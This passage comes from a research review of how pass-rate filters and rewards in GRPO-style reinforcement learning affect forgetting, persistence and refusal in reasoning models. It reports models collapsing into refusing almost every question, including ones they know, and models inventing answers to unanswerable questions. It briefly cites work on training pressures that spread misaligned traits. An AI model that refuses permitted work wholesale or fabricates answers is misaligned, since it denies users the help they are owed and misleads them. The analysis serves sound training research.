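| Qwen, hard problems | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| Qwen, easy problems | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Llama, no further training | 61.0 | 51.4 | 91.3 |
| Llama, full set | 50.4 | 51.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama, hard problems | 57.8 | 51.6 | 89.1 |

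For both models, training on hard problems alone gave a higher pass@128 than training on the full set, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that hard problems do most to expand what a model can solve. But with one run per condition, the gains over the initial models are too small to establish an expansion. The hard-only Qwen model beat its initial model by 1.1 and 0.2 points on two tests and scored lower on the third, and the hard-only Llama model scored lower than its initial model on two of the three.

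Another possible explanation is that training on hard problems changed the model less. Accuracy on them barely improved during training, and the gradients were smaller than on easy problems. A model that stays close to its starting point also keeps most of its original pass@128. But this doesn't explain why, on problems the initial model had never solved, pass@128 rose steadily with hard-only training and was higher than with the full set. Lucky sampling would affect both runs alike, so the difference suggests that the model learned something new from the hard problems.

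When Nguyen and colleagues extended the hard-only run from 512 to 2,048 updates, overall pass@128 and average accuracy on MATH-500 fell, while results on the initially unsolved problems kept improving. The model was losing the ability to solve easy problems faster than it was learning to solve hard ones. A filter with an upper pass-rate limit creates a similar training set, so a short test of such a filter could miss forgetting that appears only in a long run. However, Nguyen and colleagues ranked difficulty with an already trained model and didn't compare permanent deletion with dynamic sampling.

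### Measuring relapses

*RLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO's algorithm. They sampled 32 solutions to each validation problem and counted the problems that an earlier checkpoint could solve and a later one couldn't. The share often exceeded 10% and reached 35% for some widely separated checkpoints. If a single success in 32 attempts counts as solving a problem, chance would explain some of these losses. A problem with a constant pass rate of 0.03 would appear solved at one checkpoint and unsolved at the next 23% of the time.

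Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, checked whether a model later failed training problems it had already mastered. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which can read images, and called a problem mastered once every rollout in its group was correct. When they later reviewed mastered problems, the model gave at least one wrong answer in 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%).

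That figure alone isn't good evidence of forgetting. With groups of eight, a problem with a constant pass rate of 0.97 would produce a mixed group 22% of the time. Some problems were also reviewed more than once because they had failed an earlier review, which raises the share further.

In a more informative controlled comparison, Qin and colleagues started from one checkpoint and returned a set of mastered problems to training either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 updates. When the delayed problems returned, the model solved a smaller share of them in all 16 attempts than of the immediately reviewed ones, and the gap widened with the delay. Extra practice may have improved the early group as well as preventing losses, but either way the model still benefited from training on problems it had mastered.

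*ReSI-Math* (2026) reports a case of forgetting too large to be due to chance. Retraining a vision-language model on a single problem raised its success on that problem from 11 of 16 attempts to all 16, but its success on a related family of problems it had previously mastered fell from 64 of 64 attempts to 23. Accuracy on a separate development set fell from 78% to 75%. Training on one problem at a time is an extreme case, and a varied batch should cause smaller drops.

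### Readmission and permanent deletion

Dynamic sampling can correct forgetting because it discards only the current group of rollouts and keeps the problem in the training set. Suppose the model's pass rate on a problem drops from 1 to 0.8. The next time the program draws that problem, a group of 16 rollouts has a 97% chance of containing both correct and incorrect answers, in which case GRPO will reinforce the correct ones. Recovery is less likely if the pass rate falls close to zero, because few groups would then contain a correct answer.

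Before dynamic sampling can readmit a dropped problem, the program must also draw it again, which can take a long time in a large dataset. With DAPO's dataset and batch size, the program goes through the whole dataset in about 17 updates if half the groups are uniform. Qin and colleagues had about 123,000 problems and used 256 per update, so a full pass took about 480 updates. In a run that passes through such a dataset only once, dynamic sampling never readmits a problem.

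If a filter deletes problems permanently, they can't be readmitted, and a single lucky group of answers is enough to delete a problem that the model hasn't mastered. With a constant pass rate of 0.9, the model answers a problem correctly eight times out of eight 43% of the time. If the filter checks the problem once in each of three passes through the data, it has an 82% chance of deleting it by the end. The end-of-pass filter in *SRPO* has this weakness.

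*Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares that rule with a method that predicts which problems will produce mixed groups and allows for solved problems becoming partly unsolved again. Deletion left the fewest fully solved problems in the batches but the most fully unsolved ones, so a much smaller share of groups was useful than with prediction. Deleting solved problems can therefore fail even at its main purpose if unsolved ones replace them.

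### Keeping a pool of easy problems

A compromise is to keep solved problems but sample them less often. *MiMo* (2025), the report on a 7B reasoning model, describes this approach. The model's developers had already removed mathematics problems that an earlier version solved in more than 90% of attempts. During reinforcement learning, they moved any problem with a perfect pass rate into an easy pool and sampled from that pool with a probability of 10%.

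The MiMo team adopted the pool because dynamic sampling was wasting more and more rollouts on solved problems. Deleting those problems would have saved more rollouts, but in preliminary tests it made the policy updates unstable. *MiMo* gives no measurements of this instability and doesn't explain it, but forgetting is a possible cause. Since MiMo also used dynamic sampling, a problem from the pool could affect the reward signal only if the model had started to get it wrong sometimes.

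*Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) describes a sampler with separate pools for solved and unsolved problems. No problems reached the solved pool during a run of 250 updates, so the results don't show whether revisiting easy problems helps.

Qin and colleagues tested a more targeted version, ReMind. It places a quarter of newly mastered problems in a queue, and on every fifth update it fills 10% of the batch from that queue. A problem leaves the queue if the model solves it in every rollout and returns to the end if the model fails any. Queued problems make up about 2% of training prompts and replace new ones, so the number of rollouts stays the same.

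| Training method | Average over eight image-and-text tests |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.3 |
| GRPO, reviewing random mastered problems | 62.4 |
| GRPO, reviewing random earlier problems | 62.9 |
| GRPO with ReMind | 64.1 |
| DAPO | 61.0 |
| DAPO with ReMind | 64.5 |

The gain over DAPO suggests that dynamic sampling alone doesn't return forgotten problems soon enough. ReMind also reduced forgetting on validation problems. Among 292 problems that the initial model solved in up to half of 64 attempts, 11.0% went entirely unsolved after training with GRPO, compared with 6.8% with ReMind, a difference of about 12 problems.

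The size of the improvement in test scores is harder to believe. If only 21% of reviews produce mixed groups, ReMind adds a reward signal on about 0.4% of training prompts, yet the average rises by almost 4 points. Three further runs with ReMind all scored about 64.2, so its result is reproducible, but Qin and colleagues didn't repeat the GRPO run. An unusually low score on that run could account for part of the gap, and it would also help explain why reviewing randomly chosen earlier problems raised the score by more than 2 points.

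## Persistence and early stopping on problems with mixed outcomes

GRPO makes a model more persistent on a problem if its attempts succeed more often when it keeps working than when it stops early. A simple example shows how large this effect is and where a filter could change it.

### An example with two strategies

Suppose each rollout either stops early and guesses, which succeeds with probability a, or keeps working, which succeeds with probability b. If a share s of rollouts keeps working, the pass rate is

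p = s × b + (1 − s) × a

Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, four keep working and two of those succeed, while the other four stop early and fail. Each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The advantages add up to +2.31 for the persistent rollouts and −2.31 for the ones that stopped early, so the update favors persistence.

Now suppose a token limit cuts off all four long attempts and one of the four guesses is right. The correct guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and every other rollout gets −0.38. The advantages add up to +1.51 for the guesses and −1.51 for the long attempts, so the update favors guessing.

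Dividing the persistent rollouts' total by the group size gives the push towards persistence. Bay and Yearick's formula gives its average over many groups:

average push = E[σ] × s(1 − s)(b − a) / (p(1 − p))

E[σ] is again the average standard deviation of a group's rewards. The table is for groups of eight rollouts, half of which keep working on average.

| Problem | a | b | Pass rate | Mixed groups | Push |
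|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further work often pays | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 94% | +0.20 |
| Only further work ever succeeds | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 34% | +0.06 |
| Both strategies succeed equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 99% | 0 |
| Neither strategy ever succeeds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Both strategies always succeed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| The token limit cuts off long attempts | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 34% | −0.06 |

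If persisting and stopping early both always fail, or both always succeed, the reward carries no information about when to stop. Mixed outcomes don't guarantee such information either. When both strategies succeed half the time, almost every group contains successes and failures, but the updates toward each strategy cancel on average across groups.

The token-limit case is realistic, since Bounhar and colleagues found problems that their model never solved within 16,000 tokens but sometimes solved within 42,000. In the table, the token-limit problem and the problem that only further work can solve push the model equally hard in opposite directions. Both have the same pass rate, so a filter based on pass rates treats them the same.

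### What a filter changes in the example

Dynamic sampling favors the same strategies as plain GRPO, since it makes every push larger by the same factor.

A filter with a lower limit has a less predictable effect. A band from 0.2 to 0.8 would remove both problems with a pass rate of 0.05, the one that rewards persistence and the one that rewards guessing. The net effect depends on which kind is more common in the training set. The band also keeps some problems that reward stopping early. If the token limit reduces b to 0.2 while a is 0.3, the pass rate is 0.25, so the filter keeps the problem, and the push is −0.05.

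The most worrying case is a model that already gives up too early. Suppose guessing never solves a problem, but further work solves it half the time. If the model keeps working in half its rollouts, eight rollouts in a row will all fail only 10% of the time. If it keeps working in just 2% of them, all eight will fail 92% of the time, and a filter that deletes problems after eight failures will usually remove this one, even though the model could learn to persist from it. Even if the problem stayed in the training set, training would push the model toward persistence only about a tenth as strongly as it would if the model kept working in half its rollouts, because so few rollouts would include further work.

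The example predicts that training rewards effort on problems where effort helps and the model sometimes makes it already, but gives no signal about when to stop on problems the model always fails. Removing the filter wouldn't solve this under GRPO, since all-wrong groups have no reward signal anyway. Training would need another incentive to stop, such as a length penalty or a reward for admitting that a problem is too hard.

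### How a habit spreads to other problems

The example treats each problem separately, but a model uses the same parameters for all of them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general rule for how a habit spreads. Let ω be the factor by which one update changes the probability of a response. For any trait that a reader could recognize in the response itself,

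change in average trait level = Cov(ω, trait)

Biologists know this as the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. The push in the example is the corresponding covariance, with GRPO's advantage in place of ω. The two covariances have the same sign if the update raises the probability of each response in line with its advantage. The equation also implies that a trait can't spread if no response shows it, so a model that never persists can't learn persistence this way.

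Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The habit of following suggestions spread because it increased reward on average, even though following a wrong one reduced their reward. Persistence on never-solved problems should spread even more easily, since GRPO's reward signal never penalizes it there. However, a larger model might have learned to check the suggestions, and the experiment didn't involve persistence or a filter.

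*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) provides more direct evidence of this kind of spread. During GRPO training, it tracked problems that the model already solved on every attempt. Answers to these problems grew longer, even though such problems contribute no reward signal. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a check or a new line of reasoning, became more common on both easy and hard problems. *Anti-Length Shift* attributes the longer answers to habits that help on hard problems carrying over to easy ones. The same could happen on problems the model never solves, but that experiment didn't track any or compare filters.

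Apollo Research and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research address the same question more generally in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It focuses mainly on misaligned traits, but persistence is a trait too, and the push in the example is one of the pressures that can make it more common.

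In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, reasoning aimed at getting reward can become dominant if training is varied enough, even if such reasoning is rare at the start. By analogy, a varied set of problems that reward further work should favor persistence over tricks that succeed on only one kind of problem. A filter that removes whole types of hard tasks could weaken this effect, though neither work provides evidence about pass-rate filters.

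### Longer failures and what they mean

If training never shows a model when to stop, its failed attempts should often be long. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared failed and successful attempts on the same problems, using existing data from people and six reasoning models. The main test, H-ARC, has 400 visual puzzles.

On H-ARC, the models' failed attempts were about 2.2 times as long as their successful ones. Much of this gap reflects the difficulty of the puzzles, since failed attempts were only about 26% longer than successful ones on the same puzzle. People's successful attempts, by contrast, took about 27% longer than their failed ones.

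The result was similar on a test of intuitive reasoning. On a third test, about logical relations, Wang analyzed people and models separately and found that successful attempts were longer than failed ones in both groups. Each model made only five to eight errors on that test, so that result is uncertain.

Some of the extra text in failed attempts appears to have been unproductive. Compared with successful attempts of the same length, failures on H-ARC contained more expressions of doubt, such as "hmm" and "let me reconsider", and failures on the relations test contained more repetition.

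The four models with the most H-ARC data solved between 5% and about 20% of the puzzles, so many of these puzzles would probably have been too hard to pass a two-sided filter. Long failed attempts on them fit the prediction that models don't learn when to stop on such problems. But Wang analyzed finished models and didn't compare filters. The data also contain only one attempt per model and puzzle, so the 26% figure comes from comparing different models on the same puzzle, whereas GRPO compares repeated attempts by one model. DeepSeek-V3, which writes no separate reasoning trace, also gave longer answers when it was wrong on the relations test, so reasoning training may not be the cause of the longer failures.

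A sensible strategy can also produce long failures. Suppose a model finds the answer in about 2,000 tokens half the time. Otherwise it continues to 10,000 tokens and succeeds in a fifth of those attempts. Its successes average about 3,300 tokens and its failures 10,000, but continuing raises its success rate from 50% to 60%. Training could make this model more likely to continue after a failed start and still shorten its average response, if the model also learned to find more solutions early.

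Wang proposes an experiment to distinguish useful persistence from futile persistence. Researchers would randomly assign different token budgets to repeated attempts by the same model at the same problem. If accuracy rises with the budget, the extra work helps on average, even if many long attempts fail. In the two-strategy example, this experiment would estimate a from the short budgets and b from the long ones.

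*Re²* (2026) reports that a model trained with DAPO wrote longer answers over the course of training as it reflected more, corrected more errors and changed strategy more often. Its wrong answers were noticeably longer than its correct ones, partly because it kept trying to repair a flawed start.

The alternative method in *Re²* lets the model abandon an attempt and start again. Early in training, the model tended to do this when an attempt neared the context limit, when it kept switching between ideas, or when it resorted to trying every possibility. According to the paper, the model then persisted less with unpromising attempts. This shows that a model can learn to abandon an approach if the training method lets it benefit from doing so. The comparison doesn't establish that dynamic sampling caused the long failures, however, because it includes no run that keeps DAPO's other settings but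 removes the filter.

### When training fails to reward useful work

*Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines the problem of models committing to an answer too early. The researchers interrupted a model's reasoning at regular points and asked for a final answer. If the model already gives its eventual answer near the start, it is prematurely confident, and the rest of its reasoning probably has little influence on the result. Premature confidence differs from early stopping because a model can commit to an answer and still write at length.

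They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They controlled difficulty through the size of the numbers and compared plain GRPO with a version that penalizes early confidence. In the table, a more negative score means the model reaches the correct answer later in its reasoning.

| Puzzles and training method | Accuracy | Confidence score | Score divided by accuracy |
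|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, plain GRPO | 79.2% | −0.276 | −0.35 |
| Easier, with the penalty | 81.4% | −0.444 | −0.55 |
| Harder, plain GRPO | 19.1% | −0.018 | −0.09 |
| Harder, with the penalty | 61.1% | −0.298 | −0.49 |

The score measures how often the model gives the correct answer at each point. Attempts that never come near the correct answer add almost nothing to it, so low accuracy alone pulls the score towards zero. Dividing by accuracy roughly corrects for this. A large difference remains, so the model did seem to commit earlier on the harder puzzles after plain GRPO.

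Accuracy on the harder puzzles more than tripled with the penalty. Some of this gain came from partial credit for wrong attempts that contained the right answer partway through. But when Gai and colleagues applied the penalty only to correct attempts, accuracy still rose by 24 points. Working towards an answer step by step therefore helped on these puzzles, but plain GRPO largely failed to produce this behavior, so training does not always encourage effort where it helps.

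The share s in the two-strategy example suggests why. Gai and colleagues distinguish "reasoning utility", the gain in accuracy from gradual reasoning (roughly b − a), from "reasoning accessibility", how readily the model reasons this way early in training (roughly s). If s is close to zero, the push is small even when b is much greater than a.

Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a related effect, which the research group calls rich-get-richer dynamics. If two kinds of response both earn a high reward, the one that is more common at the start can come to dominate. A model that usually guesses, and is sometimes right, may therefore learn to guess more consistently before it has sampled enough careful attempts to learn from them.

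Gai and colleagues argue that low accessibility is the main problem on hard tasks, but the Countdown results don't clearly support this. By their measure, the easier and harder settings in the table had similar accessibility and differed in utility. Their estimate of utility may also be too low for the harder setting. They estimated utility by training one model with a penalty for early confidence and another with a reward for it, both at a strength of 1.0, whereas their successful run on the harder puzzles used 0.01 to avoid penalizing the model too much. The experiments are good evidence that plain GRPO can miss a useful way of working, but weaker evidence about why.

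Some training runs also produced models that stopped reasoning almost entirely. On one puzzle with a target of 406, such a model wrote a single expression equal to 504 and then repeated the end-of-answer marker dozens of times. When the researchers instructed one of these models to explain its thinking, it solved 59 of 100 puzzles and made 169 reasoning errors in its explanations. A model that had not stopped reasoning solved 98 and made 2 errors. The instruction required the first model to do something it had stopped doing in training, so the comparison may understate how well it could solve puzzles in its usual way.

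These runs varied the difficulty of the puzzles rather than a filter. In their mathematics experiments, Gai and colleagues kept only problems with a pass rate below 0.4, but they did so in every run. They also found that larger models were more prematurely confident even before reinforcement learning, so filtering can't be the only cause.

### Persistence in terminal agents

The choice of training data can also affect persistence without reinforcement learning. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained an 8B model to operate a computer through text commands by imitating a stronger model. They trained four versions on the same recorded sessions, cut off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. They gave each version eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

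| Cut-off in training | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Successes after recovering from an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 78 | 24 | 61 |
| 8,000 tokens | 97 | 25 | 72 |
| 12,000 tokens | 111 | 29 | 82 |
| 16,000 tokens | 110 | 26 | 83 |

Dang and colleagues conclude that short sessions make the model stop too early, while very long ones make it continue for too long. Short sessions often leave out the later stages, in which the stronger model checks its work or recovers from a mistake. Successes after an error rose with longer sessions, but only about as fast as total successes. Between 74% and 78% of successes involved recovery at every cut-off, so these counts don't show that longer sessions improved recovery in particular.

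The evidence for excessive persistence is also modest. Successful attempts averaged 12.7 rounds of commands with the longest sessions and 10.8 at the 12,000-token cut-off, and the longest sessions did not yield more successes. But successful attempts were also longer at the two shortest cut-offs than at 12,000 tokens, so persistence does not seem to simply grow with session length. The models solved different sets of tasks, which could account for some of these differences.

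Choosing sessions more carefully raised the number of successful attempts at the 16,000-token cut-off from 110 to 126. The researchers first trained the model on the early parts of the sessions, then continued with the later parts to which this model assigned the highest probability. When they used only half of the long sessions, 122 attempts still succeeded. Like a pass-rate filter, this method selects material that suits the current model. However, it selects demonstrations by their probability, while a pass-rate filter selects problems by how often the model solves them, so we can't predict the effect of such a filter from these results.

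### Experiments that change the selection of problems

No published experiment appears to change only the pass-rate filter and then measure persistence. The closest is *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models*, which compares several ways of selecting problems and reports answer length. One of them, the rule from *SRPO*, removes always-solved problems after each pass through the data. The answers of a 7B model trained on MATH with this rule became much longer late in training.

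The paper's explanation is that the rule removed too many easy problems, and that the model wrote excessively long answers, often close to the token limit, when it faced problems it couldn't solve. One would expect this from a model that has never learned when to stop. But the measurements come from the batches each method selected, which differed in difficulty. A model would probably write more on a batch of unsolvable problems even if its habits hadn't changed. Measuring every trained model on one fixed set of problems would separate changes in the model's habits from differences in batch difficulty.

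*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* linked hard problems to filler. It found that training on a single medium problem, which the model solved in some attempts, instead strengthened internal features associated with expanding, substituting and simplifying expressions. This supports the idea that problems with mixed outcomes reward productive work. The evidence is indirect, because features that accompany worked steps don't show whether a model continues after an approach fails. A single problem also can't represent the broad selection that remains after filtering.

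*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tracks small models during reinforcement learning on puzzles whose solutions are sequences of moves. On easy puzzles, training mainly made correct moves more likely. On harder ones, it more often brought out correct moves that had been very rare, but it also reinforced wrong moves more often. The models still had trouble finding continuations of more than five moves, which suggests that their ability to propose and choose moves had improved faster than their ability to search far ahead. The study grouped puzzles by difficulty for analysis and did not compare filters, so its results can't separate the effect of selecting problems from the effect of difficulty itself.

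A direct test would train copies of one model with and without a filter, using the same token limit and the same number of mixed groups per update. Researchers could then interrupt attempts at new problems after a failed start and randomly assign each one to stop or continue. Comparing the success rates would show when continuing helps. Comparing those results with the models' own decisions to stop or continue would show whether filtering makes them give up too early or continue too long.

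## Refusal and unanswerable questions when failed problems are dropped

A verifier that only compares final answers with an answer key can't distinguish an unanswerable question from one that is far too hard. Every attempt at the unanswerable question gets a reward of 0, even a refusal that correctly names the missing information. Its pass rate is therefore zero, so a filter that drops never-solved problems removes it, and the model trains only on problems that have answers.

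Some developers want filtering to remove unanswerable questions. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a mathematics dataset that came partly from scanned text and contained many faulty questions. The developers discarded the questions that DeepSeek-R1 never solved, because people who inspected them often found ambiguities or scanning errors. This is reasonable if the verifier has only an answer key, because a model can then earn reward on an unanswerable question only through a lucky guess.

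Under GRPO, keeping unanswerable questions would change little unless the reward also changed, because a group in which every rollout scores zero gives no reward signal. Refusal declines because of the problems that remain. Suppose eight rollouts on an answerable problem include four correct answers, three wrong answers and one refusal. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1, and every other rollout gets −1. The advantages of the seven attempts sum to +1 and the refusal gets −1, so the update favors attempting an answer. In the two-strategy example, refusal would be a strategy that stops early and never succeeds. The habit of always attempting an answer can then spread to questions that have no answer.

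### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this loss of refusal in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They used PPO to train four models on DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 competition problems with known answers. The models rarely refused unanswerable questions before training, and refused even less often afterwards. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. Shi and colleagues call this the "hallucination tax" because the models invent answers instead of refusing.

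To reverse the effect, they had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite DeepScaleR problems to have no definite answer, for example by deleting a condition or making it ambiguous. They call the result SUM, for Synthetic Unanswerable Math. In a manual check, about 87% of the rewrites were correct.

One SUM question concerns a set of consecutive positive integers. Someone erases one number, and the rest average 35 7/17. In the original problem the integers start at 1, so the erased number must be 7. The SUM version omits this condition, so 7, 21, 37 and 40 are all possible. After standard training, a model assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37. After training with SUM, the same model refused to answer, although it wrongly claimed that infinitely many combinations would fit. If this question were in an ordinary dataset with 7 as its reference answer, attempts that assumed the integers start at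 1 would earn the reward, so the pass rate would be above zero and a filter could keep the question.

Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with SUM questions and rewarded "I don't know" on those questions only. On answerable problems, a refusal still got 0, the same as a wrong answer. Each table cell gives the percentage after standard training, then after training with SUM.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
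|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal: UMWP | 1 / 81 | 8 / 85 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 79 |
| Refusal: SelfAware (factual) | 1 / 94 | 9 / 99 | 16 / 35 | 1 / 70 |
| Refusal: SUM test questions | 1 / 73 | 2 / 90 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 75 |
| Accuracy: GSM8K | 90 / 88 | 90 / 85 | 80 / 80 | 83 / 79 |
| Accuracy: MATH-500 | 70 / 70 | 72 / 72 | 70 / 70 | 43 / 40 |
| Accuracy: OlympiadBench | 25 / 23 | 25 / 23 | 23 / 22 | 11 / 9 |
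| Accuracy: Minerva | 24 / 22 | 23 / 19 | 17 / 17 | 17 / 19 |
| Accuracy: AMC 2023 | 55 / 47 | 57 / 50 | 57 / 47 | 15 / 12 |

Average accuracy over the five answerable tests fell by between 2.0 and 3.6 points. The three Qwen models lost the most on AMC 2023, between 7 and 10 points, but that test has only 40 problems. The smallest model barely learned to refuse when SUM questions made up 10% of the training data, but its refusal rate reached about 90% when they made up 30%. Larger shares also reduced accuracy more. With half the data unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

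Shi and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion when they interpret the high refusal rates on SelfAware as evidence that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. All the answerable tests were mathematical, so a model that refused every factual question would also have scored close to 100% on SelfAware. Every SUM question ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, so the results may not carry over to prompts without that instruction.

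The study shows the effect of training only on answerable problems, but it didn't test a pass-rate filter. A filter would reinforce that effect by removing any unanswerable questions included in the data by mistake.

A filter could also remove SUM questions. Only a refusal earns the reward on these questions, so their pass rate is the model's refusal rate. If a model refuses in 2% of attempts and makes eight attempts per question, a filter that deletes never-solved problems would remove about 85% of the questions meant to teach refusal. At a refusal rate of 30%, it would remove only about 6%. Developers should therefore exempt these questions from the filter, at least until the model refuses more often.

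### Rewarding a refusal more than a wrong answer

SUM works only if the developer knows which questions are unanswerable. A three-valued reward doesn't need this information. It gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this reward with GRPO to train models on factual questions.

The table gives the advantages in four possible groups of eight rollouts.

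| Group | Each correct answer | Each refusal | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 refusal, 7 wrong | n/a | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1 correct, 1 refusal, 6 wrong | +2.34 | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| 4 correct, 1 refusal, 3 wrong | +0.94 | −0.13 | −1.21 |
| 8 wrong | n/a | n/a | 0 |

If one of the eight answers is a refusal and the other seven are wrong, the group provides a training signal, and the refusal is reinforced as strongly as a single correct answer would be. But if the model never refuses, all eight answers get −1 and the group has zero variance, so the model can't learn to refuse until it has sampled at least one refusal. At a refusal rate of 1%, only about 8% of groups contain a refusal, and at 0.1% fewer than 1% do.

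A refusal gets a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, derive the same threshold from expected rewards. An attempt that succeeds with probability p has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so refusing has the higher expected reward when p is below one half. The second row of the table is a counterexample to Wei and colleagues' description of refusal as penalized in groups with at least one correct answer.

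With a three-valued reward, the exact filtering rule also matters. DAPO's rule counts correct answers, so it would discard the group with one refusal and seven wrong answers, even though the group could provide a training signal for GRPO. Training software differs in the measure it uses for filtering. A sample configuration in nano-verl's *Recipe*, part of the documentation for a training library, filters on a measure called "acc" and lists reward-based measures as alternatives. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* describes a filter that keeps groups with a nonzero standard deviation. That filter would keep this group if the program computes the standard deviation from the three-valued reward.

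If "acc" counts only correct answers, a filter based on it would keep only groups with at least one correct answer and remove the groups that most strongly favor refusal. Unlike dynamic sampling with a right-or-wrong reward, this filter would change what the model learns. No published experiment appears to compare the two rules.

Wei and colleagues' results show how much the reward matters. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it retrieved documents to consult.

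| Reward in training | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| +1 correct, −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Three-valued, refusal −0.5 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| Three-valued, refusal 0 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| Three-valued, refusal +0.5 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

With the right-or-wrong reward, the model almost stopped refusing. Compared with that run, the three-valued reward halved the share of wrong answers but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. A bonus for refusing reduced errors further but lowered accuracy by another 6 points.

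Wei and colleagues also tried using failed questions to teach refusal. They sampled 256 answers to each question before training, and if none was correct, they rewarded the model only for refusing to answer it. A pass-rate filter uses the same test but deletes the question instead of changing its reward. The method helped with the right-or-wrong reward. With the three-valued reward it slightly lowered the average score, which they attribute to labels that went out of date as the model improved.

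Pan and colleagues instead adjust the advantage of each refusal during training. If a fraction p̂ of a group's attempted answers is correct, they add 1 − 2p̂, which encourages refusal on hard questions and discourages it on easy ones. The adjustment has no effect on a group without refusals. Their method beat the plain three-valued reward on 17 of 31 test sets in a single training run, so the evidence for an improvement is weak.

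### Refusing too much

A larger penalty for wrong answers can make a model refuse almost every problem. If the penalty is λ, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the chance of being correct exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) trained a 1.5B Qwen model on GSM8K, where about 70% of its answers were initially correct. At that accuracy, the break-even penalty is about 2.3. The model kept answering with a penalty of about 3, perhaps because its accuracy improved before it learned to refuse. With a penalty of about 9, it refused at least 97% of the test problems by the end of both runs.

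Refusal can also spread to questions the model reliably gets right. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of factual questions it usually got right and others it usually got wrong. Within ten updates, its median probability of attempting the questions it knew fell from 100% to below 1%. When forced to answer them, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

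A control run trained the model in the same way but without the reward signal on the hard questions. The model's median probability of attempting the questions it knew stayed at 100%. This control resembles a filter that drops questions below a minimum pass rate, since both remove feedback from questions the model usually fails. The result suggests that such a filter can prevent excessive refusal under this kind of reward. But it would do so by removing the questions the model should refuse, so the model would get little practice in telling them apart from questions it should attempt.

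Che and colleagues point out that discarding groups with uniform rewards wouldn't prevent the collapse, because it doesn't change the average direction of the reward update. They recommend requiring the model to give an answer and a confidence estimate for every question during training, then withholding low-confidence answers when people use it. With this method, the share of questions the 1.5B model would answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%.

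### Adding refusals to failed groups

Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, address the problem of a model that never refuses. They study "futile reasoning", in which a model works on a problem beyond its ability and presents a wrong answer instead of admitting failure. Their measure, the futile rate, is

futile rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals)

A model that refuses everything has a futile rate of zero, so the measure is informative only alongside accuracy.

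They trained two Qwen3 models on Countdown puzzles with four, six or eight numbers, using GRPO and the three-valued reward. For every wrong rollout, their method, CaRL, adds a second version to the batch. This version keeps the working but replaces the final answer with a refusal and a short summary of what the model tried. It gets a reward of 0, compared with −1 for the original.

If all eight rollouts in a group are wrong, CaRL adds eight refusals. The refusals then get an advantage of +1 and the wrong answers −1, so the model learns to refuse from a group that would otherwise have given no signal. If seven are correct and one is wrong, the single added refusal gets −1, so the method discourages refusal on problems the model usually solves. A program that combined CaRL with dynamic sampling would have to add the refusals before filtering, because otherwise the filter would discard the all-wrong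 groups.

Guan and colleagues also tested the trained models on Sudoku, which was not in the training data. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by the futile rate, both in percent.

| Training | 8B, Countdown | 8B, Sudoku | 14B, Countdown | 14B, Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
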